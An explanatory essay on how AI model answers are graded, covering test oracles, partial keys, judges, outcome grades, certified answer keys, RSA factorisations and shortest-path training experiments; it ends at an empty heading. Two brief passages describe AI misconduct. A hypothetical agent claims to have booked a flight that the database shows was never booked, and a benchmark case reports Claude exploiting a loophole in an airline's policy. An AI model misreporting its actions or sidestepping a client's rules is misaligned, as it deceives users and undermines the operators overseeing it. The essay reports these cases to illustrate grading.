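# Benchmarks with provable answer keys, and what synthetic tests can show about real use of AI models

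## Ways to grade a model's answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a program that generates tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers compare AI models by giving them all the same tasks, grading their answers, and reporting a result such as the share that passed. In the simplest benchmarks, a model answers a question and stops. In others, it works as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that this term still has no widely accepted definition, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a workable one: an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight.

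Every score relies on a person, document or program to determine which answers pass. For some tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a road network, a computer can prove which answers are right. Nobody can prove that a holiday plan is good, so people or other AI models judge it, or the company that sold it finds out afterwards whether the customers were happy with the trip.

Agents are harder to grade because they take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the final state of the environment it worked in. For example, an agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only this closing message would pass the agent, but querying the database would reveal the failure.

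### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. After running a program on some input, they need a way to tell whether the output is right. The computer scientist William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a later passage, which the software-testing site DevelopSense reprints, he describes the oracle as a mechanism outside the program that can be as simple as a table, values worked out by hand, or an informal description of the design.

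Often there is no oracle, meaning no mechanism for deciding whether an answer is correct. Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in principle but using it would be impractical. She thought this was usually the case. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts her argument that testers make do with partial oracles, which catch some wrong answers without supplying the right one. For example, someone who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

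Kaner then cites the tester Doug Hoffman, who argued that a test can make two kinds of mistake even when the expected output is fully stated. One is a miss, where a faulty program passes. If a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and then prints 4, it matches the expected output, but something is badly wrong with it. The other is a false alarm, where a program fails despite working correctly. A test may expect a page from a network printer within a minute and record a failure when the page is late, even though the printer was correctly finishing someone else's long document.

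Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey from 2015, put the same two mistakes into formal terms. Let *D* be an oracle, a function that returns true or false for a record *a* of what a tester did and what the system did in response. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts really is correct;
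- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct.

An unsound oracle misses errors, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases, and that oracles in general cannot be both sound and complete.

Their survey also ranks the available oracles. The best is a formal specification, against which a program can check all of the system's behaviour. A tester without one can derive an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the software or its documentation. If that isn't possible either, the tester can look for faults that are obvious without a specification, such as crashes. The last resort is a person who inspects the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey collected, 317 concerned specified oracles, and only 56 concerned what to do when no automatic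 oracle is available.

Human checking comes last in this order because it is slow and expensive, both in writing the tests and in going through the results, not because it is the least trustworthy. Barr and colleagues grant that a person may know undocumented expectations and norms of the field, knowledge that an automatic check lacks.

The problem is worse for AI agents than for ordinary software. A conventional program usually has one correct output for a given input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an agent may give a different acceptable answer each time it runs the same query, and that which answers are acceptable can depend on who asked, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies. An oracle for an agent therefore has to accept a range of answers and still catch failures.

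### Four sources of a grade

A grade for an AI model's answer can come from a provable answer key, a partial key, a judge, or the outcome in the world. A good way to tell these sources apart is to ask who could dispute the grade, and with what evidence. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software, similarly recommends asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. For the request "get me from A to D", that evidence is different for each source.

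The problem can first be treated as a puzzle. Buses run between four stops, and the task states every travel time: four minutes between A and B, two between A and C, one between B and C, five between B and D, and eight between C and D. Changing buses takes no time, and the traveller wants only the shortest total time from A to D. Only four routes between them avoid visiting a stop twice.

| Route | Minutes | Changes |
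|---|---|---|
| A–C–B–D | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 2 |
| A–B–D | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 |
| A–C–D | 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 |
| A–B–C–D | 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 | 2 |

Going back to a stop can only add minutes, so the table proves that A–C–B–D is the fastest route. An answer key is provable when its correctness follows from the task statement in this way. A larger network has too many routes to list, so the proof takes more ingenuity. This example is one of the trivial cases where the ground truth can be established, and a key that accepts only A–C–B–D is both sound and complete. Someone could still dispute a grade by finding an arithmetic error or a bug in the scoring program, and a recount would settle it. They couldn't dispute it because they prefer fewer bus changes, since the number of changes isn't part of the task.

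A travel app in a real city has no complete answer key, but its developers can write a partial one, which covers only some of what makes an answer good. A program can check that every bus in the reply exists, that each one leaves after the previous one arrives, and that the traveller reaches D by nine o'clock. A route with five changes and a forty-minute wait in the rain would still pass. Anyone can dispute a partial key's results by producing a bad answer that it accepts or a good one that it rejects, and people have done both.

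SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real bug reports from public software projects, is the best-known example of grading that passes bad answers. It accepts a repair if the project's tests then run successfully. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2024 re-analysis by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that many of the recorded successes came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked to the model. After correction, the success rate of one representative agent fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. That agent is long obsolete, but the weakness is in the grading method.

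The Anthropic guide gives an example of the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench. The benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, though an airline might well count it as a failure.

The third source, a judge, is a person or an AI model that grades by opinion, with or without written criteria. Shown the table of routes, one judge might prefer A–B–D because avoiding a change is worth an extra minute, while another might disagree. Unless they share a criterion that decides the case, neither can show that the other is wrong. Anthropic advises people who write tasks that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an answer, and that the task needs more work if they would not.

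The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge", common in the literature for grading by a large language model, can mislead here. Mughal and Bilal argue that it names the mechanism that produces the verdict but not the reason to trust that verdict. A language model that compares a reply with the table above is applying a provable key, though perhaps clumsily. If the same model is asked whether the route is "sensible", its verdict depends on whatever it absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies in their review use no specification to reach a verdict, which lets the method work on undocumented software but makes a challenged result hard to defend. Researchers can separately measure how often judges err.

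Finally, the traveller can simply make the journey while somebody looks at the clock. An outcome grade is a grade read off from what happened in the world after the answer was used: minutes taken, money earned, customers who returned. The measurement itself leaves little to argue about, apart from a faulty clock. The argument shifts to responsibility. If a burst water main adds ten minutes to the fastest route, the traveller arrives late and the advice was still good. (Anthropic uses "outcome" more narrowly, for the state of the test environment when the agent stops. A reservation in a simulated database is an outcome in that sense, but checking for it is the work of a partial key, since no passenger ever flies.)

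One task can combine several grading methods. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a support agent deals with a frustrated customer who wants a refund. A program checks that the refund went through and did not exceed $100, while a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. A single pass mark would hide the fact that a customer could contest the refund result with a bank statement but could contest the empathy result only with a different opinion.

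### A correct grade and a justified conclusion

People who argue about a benchmark often confuse whether its grades are correct with what they show about the model.

A scoring program can give wrong grades even when its answer key is right. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. τ-bench's scoring function compares the database at the end of a session with the one a reference solution would have produced. It creates the reference version by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's version. The first score is unaffected because the function records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's harness, the software that runs the tests and collects the results, scored each session again after it had ended. By then the database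 held the reference version, regardless of what the agent had done.

Across 4,320 sessions, the harness had recorded 4,194 database passes. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and because the error varied between agents, it also changed which one ranked first. Chen argues that nobody thinks to test the scoring function because benchmark users treat it as the definition of success.

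Even a provably correct grade does not show how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model correctly answers A–C–B–D to the bus puzzle. A program that picked one of the four routes at random would get the same grade a quarter of the time, and a model that had seen the puzzle in training could repeat the answer without working anything out.

The same grades can produce very different scores, depending on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 75% of its attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic suggests the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second for customer-facing agents, which users expect to work every time.

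In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *New Report*, a summary of a technical publication on the statistics of AI evaluation. *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because the test questions are themselves a sample. When NIST analysed results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it noted that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A higher score on the test is therefore not always good reason to expect a higher score on a new set of similar questions.

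Even generalized accuracy concerns only more questions of the same kind, while people usually want to know about an ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that an agent's score of 82% does not show that it has 82% of the intended capability. This applies to benchmarks whose graders follow fixed rules and return the same verdict every time. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure, and there is evidence that benchmark labels are a poor guide to this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as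 the way of scoring, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a label.

The largest step is from one kind of task to a whole occupation. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls this distance a "meaning gap" and describes how people cross it. Developers tune a model on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, which measures the repair of reported bugs, then announce that the model is better at coding. Readers repeat the broader claim, which may influence a decision about deployment. Each move is understandable on its own, and all of them could happen even if every grade in the original table were correct.

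## Provable answer keys and how they work

For some tasks, an evaluator can grade every answer without exercising any judgement. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The task statement fully specifies which answers are correct.
2. A procedure exists that decides whether a given answer meets the specification.
3. Someone has proved that the procedure gives the right verdict, and the grading program carries it out without error.
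4. The program can read the model's answer in only one way.

If all four premises hold, the grade follows from the task statement by logic and arithmetic. Premises 1 and 4 are about wording, and either can bring judgement back into the grading. Premises 2 and 3 are about mathematics and software, and a small example shows what is needed to meet them.

### Finding the shortest route

The bus puzzle had four possible routes, so listing them all proved the answer. A network of twenty stops with a direct link between every pair has about 17 quadrillion routes from one stop to another. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a much faster method than listing every route in 1959.

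Suppose five two-way roads connect four stops. Their lengths are A–B 2, A–C 5, B–C 1, B–D 7 and C–D 3, and the task is to find the shortest route from A to D. Dijkstra's algorithm labels each stop with the length of the shortest route from A found so far. A's label starts at 0 and all the others start at infinity. At each step, the algorithm settles the unsettled stop with the smallest label, which makes that label final. It then lowers the label of any neighbour that can be reached by a shorter route through the stop it just settled.

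| Stop settled | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The direct roads from A give B a label of 2 and C a label of 5. B has the smaller label, so the algorithm settles it next. The route through B lowers C's label to 2 + 1 = 3 and gives D a label of 2 + 7 = 9. The algorithm then settles C, which lowers D's label to 3 + 3 = 6. D's label came from C, C's from B and B's from A, so the shortest route is A–B–C–D.

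The algorithm can make the smallest label final because no road has a negative length. Any other route to that stop must first pass through a different unsettled stop, and the route to that other stop is already at least as long. This argument applies at every step, which proves that the algorithm is correct for all such networks, however large.

### A certificate for the answer

The final labels 0, 2, 3 and 6 are also a certificate, meaning extra data that lets anyone confirm the answer quickly. The check is to compare each road's length with the difference between the labels at its two ends.

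| Road | Length | Difference between labels | Spare length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A–C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B–D | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| C–D | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No road is shorter than the difference between its labels. A traveller from A to D has to climb from label 0 to label 6, and a road of length 2 can't raise the label by more than 2. Every route must therefore have a length of at least 6. In symbols, let a route visit the stops v₀ = A, v₁, …, vₖ = D, let *c* be the length of a road, and let *L* be the label of a stop. Then

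*c*(v₀, v₁) + … + *c*(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ≥ [*L*(v₁) − *L*(v₀)] + … + [*L*(vₖ) − *L*(vₖ₋₁)] = *L*(D) − *L*(A) = 6,

because all the labels in between cancel out. The length of A–B–C–D is exactly 6, so no route can beat it. The proof takes five subtractions, and the person doing them needn't have heard of Dijkstra. It would be just as good if the labels had come from a lucky guess.

Suppose a model answers A–C–D. The route is valid because both roads exist, but its length is 5 + 3 = 8, which is 2 (33%) more than the minimum. The table shows where the model went wrong, because road A–C has a spare length of 2, which accounts for the whole excess.

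### Computing, checking and planting a key

An evaluator can obtain a provable answer key by computing the right answer, by checking the model's proposed answer, or by choosing an answer first and building the task around it.

Running Dijkstra's algorithm on the five roads produces a computed key. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has computed keys for 10,000 problems of ten kinds, built on networks sampled from real data such as flight routes and research collaborations. A script grades each reply by extracting the proposed path or group, checking whether it meets the problem's basic requirements, and comparing its score with the optimum. The script then labels the reply "correct", "suboptimal", "hallucinatory" (in the right format but breaking the problem's rules) or "missing".

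One benchmark problem lists five researchers and asks for the largest group in which everyone has collaborated with everyone else. The answer is Claudiu, Daniel, Nicola and Valentin. One model named only Daniel, Nicola and Valentin, which is a valid group but one person short. Another named four people, including Fabien and Claudiu, who had not worked together. A grader that checked only the size of the group would have passed this second answer and failed the valid group of three. Asking for the members' names also makes lucky guesses much less likely to pass.

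A checker, or verifier, tests a proposed answer without a reference answer. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, give the example of Sudoku, which can be hard to complete but is easy to verify. The verifier only has to confirm that the model kept the given digits and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. He and colleagues therefore describe a task as a question paired with a verifier, whereas most datasets pair a question with a reference answer. A verifier can also accept every right answer when a question has several.

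Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs. A person or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A valid proof passes even if nobody has thought of it before.

An evaluator plants a key by choosing the answer first and building the question from it. For example, they can multiply 53 by 61 and then ask for the prime factors of 3,233. A number that small is easy to factor, but if the two primes have a hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them in almost no time, while recovering them from the product is very hard.

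Planting guarantees that a right answer exists but not that it is the only one. Factoring has only one answer because every whole number has just one set of prime factors. But a Sudoku setter who fills in a grid and then erases too many digits may leave a puzzle with several solutions. If the grading program compares replies with the original grid, it will reject any other correct solution, so the planted key is incomplete in Barr and colleagues' sense. A program that checks whether the reply solves the puzzle avoids this problem. Optimisation tasks are more awkward, because a setter can hide a short route in a random network without proving that there is no shorter one.

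The way a setter plants answers can also skew the tasks. Products of two large primes, for example, are rare and unusually hard to factor. A setter who wants ordinary random numbers with known factors can use Eric Bach's 1988 algorithm, which generates the numbers and their factors together without factoring anything.

### Grading answers that nobody knew

A key can be computed only for problems that an existing program can solve. Checked and planted keys don't have this limit. For example, the challenge numbers for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, were each made by multiplying two primes. Some have never been publicly factored, but a proposed answer can still be checked by multiplication.

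Anyone who knows the two primes behind an RSA public number can read messages encrypted with it. In 1991 the company RSA Laboratories began publishing such numbers and offering prizes for their factors, to find out how hard factoring was in practice. It generated the numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, and the planted key with it. Anyone could still check a proposed answer by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the published number.

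RSA-896, a number of 270 decimal digits, joined the list in 2001 with a prize of $75,000. Nobody had factored it when the contest closed in 2007. Stephen Weis reports in *RSA-896* (2026) that he factored it with Claude on September 19, 2026, and his page prints the number and both factors. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Matching the last three digits proves little, but a computer can do the full multiplication in a fraction of a second.

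*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Finding the factors then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the processors would otherwise have been idle and that Weis is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His employer would be a reason for caution in many evaluations, but it doesn't affect the grade here because Anthropic's competitors can check the factors by multiplying them.

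The grade doesn't depend on the method either. When Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the slightly smaller RSA-260 on September 3, he announced it by posting a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260". At first his only explanation was a remark about pencil and paper, which may have been a joke. Anyone could still confirm the result with a single division, as the journalist Peter Hall pointed out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Cook printed both factors the same day in *New RSA number factored*.

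Hall also found conflicting reports about whether Cognition's AI, Devin, had played any part, and multiplication cannot settle that. Similarly, the factors of RSA-896 are certainly right, but working out how much credit belongs to Claude, Weis, the developers of the original software or a thousand processors requires knowing the project's history.

A provable key also doesn't show that a task is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring must be difficult, and rumours spread in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time method, meaning one where the work grows only moderately as the numbers get longer. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. If such a method appeared, every factoring key would still be correct, but the tasks would no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

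Proof assistants can also check proofs that people do not yet understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimisation problems are hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that people had understood almost none of the new results. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI, but Lean could still check the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant by the conjecture, which falls under premise 1.

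### When the solver has bugs

The program that computed an answer key may be faulty even if its algorithm has been proved correct, because the programmer may have implemented it incorrectly. Testing the program is only a limited help. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah observe in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that testing requires varied inputs with known solutions, and that if those were easy to find, there would be little need for the program.

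Mature software can fail on tiny problems. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from version 4.2 of the mathematics package Mathematica. When someone asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, the program returned 2, although no such number exists. When asked for the largest, it returned infinity.

McConnell and colleagues also describe a bug in LEDA, a popular library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. The program used a well-known, correct algorithm, and the developers tested it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossing lines. Mehlhorn and Näher needed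 several days to find the mistake.

Their remedy was to make the program prove each answer. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* along with a certificate *w*. A separate checker accepts the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*, so nobody has to trust the algorithm itself. In the route puzzle, the labels 0, 2, 3 and 6 are the certificate.

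A planarity program needs two kinds of certificate. If it says that a connected graph is planar, it supplies the order in which the lines leave each point. From this the checker can count the regions *f* that the layout creates, and it accepts the layout if *n* + *f* = *m* + 2, where *n* is the number of points and *m* the number of lines. If the program says that the graph is non-planar, it points to a part of the graph that is impossible to draw without a crossing. One such pattern has five points, each joined to the other four. The other has two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. (Extra points along the lines make no difference.)

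The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of these two patterns. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user doesn't need to know this theorem, which explains only why a certificate can always be found. The user only needs to understand that a graph containing one of the patterns can't be planar. A simpler case is certifying that 3 is the greatest common divisor of 15 and 21. A program can return the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 divides the right-hand side, so it must also divide 3 and can't be larger than 3.

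If a faulty solver puts a wrong answer in a benchmark's key, every model that gets the task right loses a point. When answers must come with certificates, the checker rejects the faulty entry, and the evaluator can repair the task or throw it out. A rejection doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or only the certificate, but a benchmark builder with plenty of other tasks can drop the task without finding out.

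The checker is a program too, but it is usually much shorter than the solver. This makes it easier to inspect, and it is sometimes short enough for a formal proof that its code is correct. Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn describe how researchers verified several of LEDA's checkers, written in C, using two verification tools, and then explore using only one of the tools for the whole verification. McConnell and colleagues also mention a formal proof for an implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm. A complete proof would also have to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor. McConnell and colleagues cite a version of the Pentium chip that sometimes divided incorrectly because a table in its hardware was incomplete. An evaluator worried about such errors can run a second checker, written by a different programmer, on a different machine.

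A subtler danger is that somebody may forget a condition that the proof behind a checker depends on. McConnell and colleagues give three tests for a full table that labels each stop with its shortest distance from a starting point. The start must have the label 0. No stop's label may exceed a neighbour's label plus the length of the road from that neighbour. Every stop except the start must have at least one neighbour for which the two are equal. They prove that a table that passes all three tests is correct, provided that every road's length is greater than zero.

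Their counterexample has a road of length 1 from the start *s* to *u*, and roads of length 0 between *u* and *v* in both directions. A table that labels all three stops 0 passes because the labels on *u* and *v* support each other, although the true distance to both is 1. The proof for A–B–C–D avoids this problem because it compares the labels with the length of an actual route. A checker that receives only the labels needs a stronger test whenever zero-length roads are possible.

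Premise 3 is weaker still when nobody has proved anything about the checking code. He et al. used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write task generators and verifiers from about 100 keywords, with eight attempts at each. The same model then reviewed the code and the questions, sent faulty ones back for revision and discarded those that failed again. After a further test of difficulty, 418 sets of tasks remained. He et al. report that the remaining verifiers hardly ever crash, but this doesn't count verifiers that run without crashing and give the wrong verdict. They built the tasks as training material, where an occasional wrong verdict may do little harm. If a benchmark were made the same way, its grades would look provable but would partly depend on a language model's review of the checking code.

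### When proving the optimum costs too much

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. These algorithms cover most of an introductory algorithms course, including shortest paths and the maximum flow through a network. For tasks like these, an evaluator can prove that an answer is the best possible with little computation, even when the network is large.

In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Checking that a proposed trip is valid and adding up its length is easy, but there is no known type of short certificate, like the four labels, that would prove for every network that no shorter trip exists. If every pair of cities has a direct link, nine cities allow 20,160 different round trips and twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion. Cleverer methods avoid listing them all, but no known method is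 guaranteed to find the shortest trip in polynomial time.

Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is what "P = NP" means. Most experts think P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded that statement as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

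Accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't always make a problem easier. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems remain NP-hard even if one wants only a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides. The conjecture is now proved, so evaluators who want provable keys for those problems can't expect a fast general method for finding these better approximations.

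But these results are about the worst case, and an evaluator can choose the tasks. Tang and colleagues included six NP-complete problems in GraphArena and kept the graphs small enough for exhaustive search to find the optimum. The graphs have at most 30 points, or at most 20 for the travelling salesman problem.

For larger tasks, an evaluator can often prove that the optimum lies within a range. Suppose a solver finds a round trip of 105 km and proves that no trip can be shorter than 100 km. If a model proposes a trip of 110 km, its answer is between 4.8% and 10% too long. This grade is less precise than the 33% for A–C–D, but just as certain. Without the lower bound, the evaluator can only compare the model's trip with the best one found so far, which isn't proven optimal and which a strong model may beat.

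Some clear questions have no general procedure for answering them. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. An evaluator can still test a model on such questions by writing programs whose behaviour is known, or by requiring the model to supply a formal proof. Otherwise, if a model correctly says that a program never stops but doesn't prove it, there may be no way to grade the answer.

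### Advantages for the evaluator

When the premises hold, everyone who grades an answer gets the same result. A sceptic can therefore easily audit a score by writing a new grading program, running it on the published tasks and replies, and looking for differences. Chen found inflated scores in τ-bench because replaying the agents' actions gave different results.

Provable keys also allow partial credit based on exactly how far an answer is from the best one. In the five-road network, A–C–D is 33% too long, A–B–D is 50% too long, and A–C–B–D, with a length of 13, is 117% too long. These distances are not open to dispute, though the evaluator still has to choose how many points each route deserves.

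An instance generator, the program that produces the individual tasks, can supply new ones almost without limit. If each of the five roads can have any whole-number length from 1 to 10, there are 100,000 versions of the puzzle, and the same grading code works for all of them. Memorising published answers helps a model little when the evaluator generates new tasks on the day of the test. Many of the 100,000 versions are nearly the same puzzle, though. Earlier collections relied on a few handmade generators and produced repetitive problems, according to He and colleagues, who therefore automated the writing of generators. Tang and colleagues looked for variety in real networks.

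Finally, the evaluator can adjust the difficulty. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a model has to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. The grid grows from 3 by 3 at the first level to 7 by 7 at the fifth. With factoring, the evaluator can set problems far beyond current abilities by choosing longer primes. Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260, although this depends on several assumptions, including that nobody finds a better algorithm.

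A larger task isn't necessarily harder for a language model, so evaluators who set difficulty levels also have to measure how hard they are. He et al. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks at all five difficulty levels and kept only those where its success rate fell significantly as the level rose. They removed the rest, often because the model solved nearly everything at every level or solved nothing.

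## What experiments with computed answer keys have shown

A researcher with a computed key can change one thing about a model's training or the tasks, grade thousands of new answers, and know that the grading stayed the same. The researcher can then look for the cause of failures as well as count them. The key can also cover the steps towards an answer, so it can reveal a wrong step even when the final answer is right.

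### Training small models on shortest paths

Language models often solve small problems but fail on larger ones of the same kind. The reason is hard to find by testing a commercial model, because the cause could be its training data, its training method or the way it produces answers, and outsiders rarely know whether a test task resembles anything in that data. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch and varying each factor separately.

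The training map was a grid of 50 by 40 points with some links missing. In the first stage of training, the models read 10 million random walks through this map and the maps reserved for testing, which taught them which points are neighbours. A model could then get from one point to another without an illegal move, but it never found the shortest route. In the second stage, the models saw shortest routes of up to 20 steps, on the training map only. Given two points, a model had to write the directions (east, south, east and so on) without reasoning first. The grading program accepted any route of the minimum length.

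On three new maps that shared no points with the training map, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. The maps were new only in that the models had seen no shortest routes on them, since the random walks had already covered their layout. Tong and colleagues compare this to learning a rule in English and then applying it in another language one already knows.

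To look for an explanation inside the models, they trained a small separate network to read a model's internal activity and estimate which of ten bands the remaining distance to the destination fell into. On a map it had not trained on, the network picked the right band about 86% of the time when reading the sixth of the model's eight layers, compared with 36% when reading the first. A model that tracks this distance could use the rule "move closer to the destination" on any map, though the experiment doesn't prove that the models use this rule.

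Success fell on longer routes, to 77.4% for those of 21 to 30 steps and 53.0% for those of 31 to 40.

### Recursive instability

The decline has two plausible explanations. A longer route gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so even a small error rate on short stretches adds up. Alternatively, the model may be able to solve each stretch separately but fail when it has to produce them all in one answer, which Tong and colleagues call recursive instability.

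To tell them apart, they cut each long route into two parts, both within the trained length, and asked the model for each part separately. The success rate on whole routes then splits as follows:

P(whole) = P(whole | both parts) × P(both parts) + P(whole, but not both parts)

| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts right when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
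| Whole route right, given that both parts were right | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole route right, although at least one part was wrong | 8.2% | 6.1% |

Accuracy on the longer routes was 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530, or 53%. If the models had combined the parts as reliably as they did on the shorter routes, accuracy would have been 0.811 × 0.796 + 0.061, or about 71%. Failures on the parts themselves explain roughly 7 points of the 24-point fall. The other 18 or so points come from routes whose parts the models could solve separately.

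The term describes this pattern but does not explain what goes wrong inside the network. Sequence length alone is not an obvious cause, because the random walks were much longer than any of the shortest routes. When a model failed on a route of 10 to 20 steps, it usually still reached the destination by a valid but longer route, whereas on routes of 40 to 50 steps, about half of the failures never reached it. Accepting every valid route, however long, raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

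### Attempts to fix the long routes

With the same number of training examples, the models learned more from many different questions than from many solutions to fewer questions. When that number was small, one solution per question gave 94% success on new maps, while 32 solutions per question gave 82%. The examples also had to cover enough of the training map. When they included only 4% of its points, pairing each point with more destinations raised success from 8% to 29%. When they included 32%, it raised success from 47% to 91%.

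None of this fixed the failure on longer routes. Adding a few examples slightly longer than the target routes did help. For routes of 30 steps, success rose to nearly 90% when examples of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Examples of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and examples of 80 steps made the models worse. Tong and colleagues say that the slightly longer examples "rescue" performance. But a model trained on routes of 32 steps no longer has to go beyond its training to find one of 30, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause of the failure than as a way for models to overcome it themselves.

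Changing the training method did not help either. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and is rewarded according to the result, here with 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. Supervised models got worse when trained for too long. Reinforcement learning stayed stable for 20 passes through the data but never beat the best supervised model. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because a program can easily produce perfect solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning may help more where good solutions are hard to write but easy to check.

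Finally, the researchers had the models produce ten answers and kept either the most common or the shortest. Keeping the shortest answer improved results, but the models still succeeded less often as the routes grew longer.

### More information from each answer

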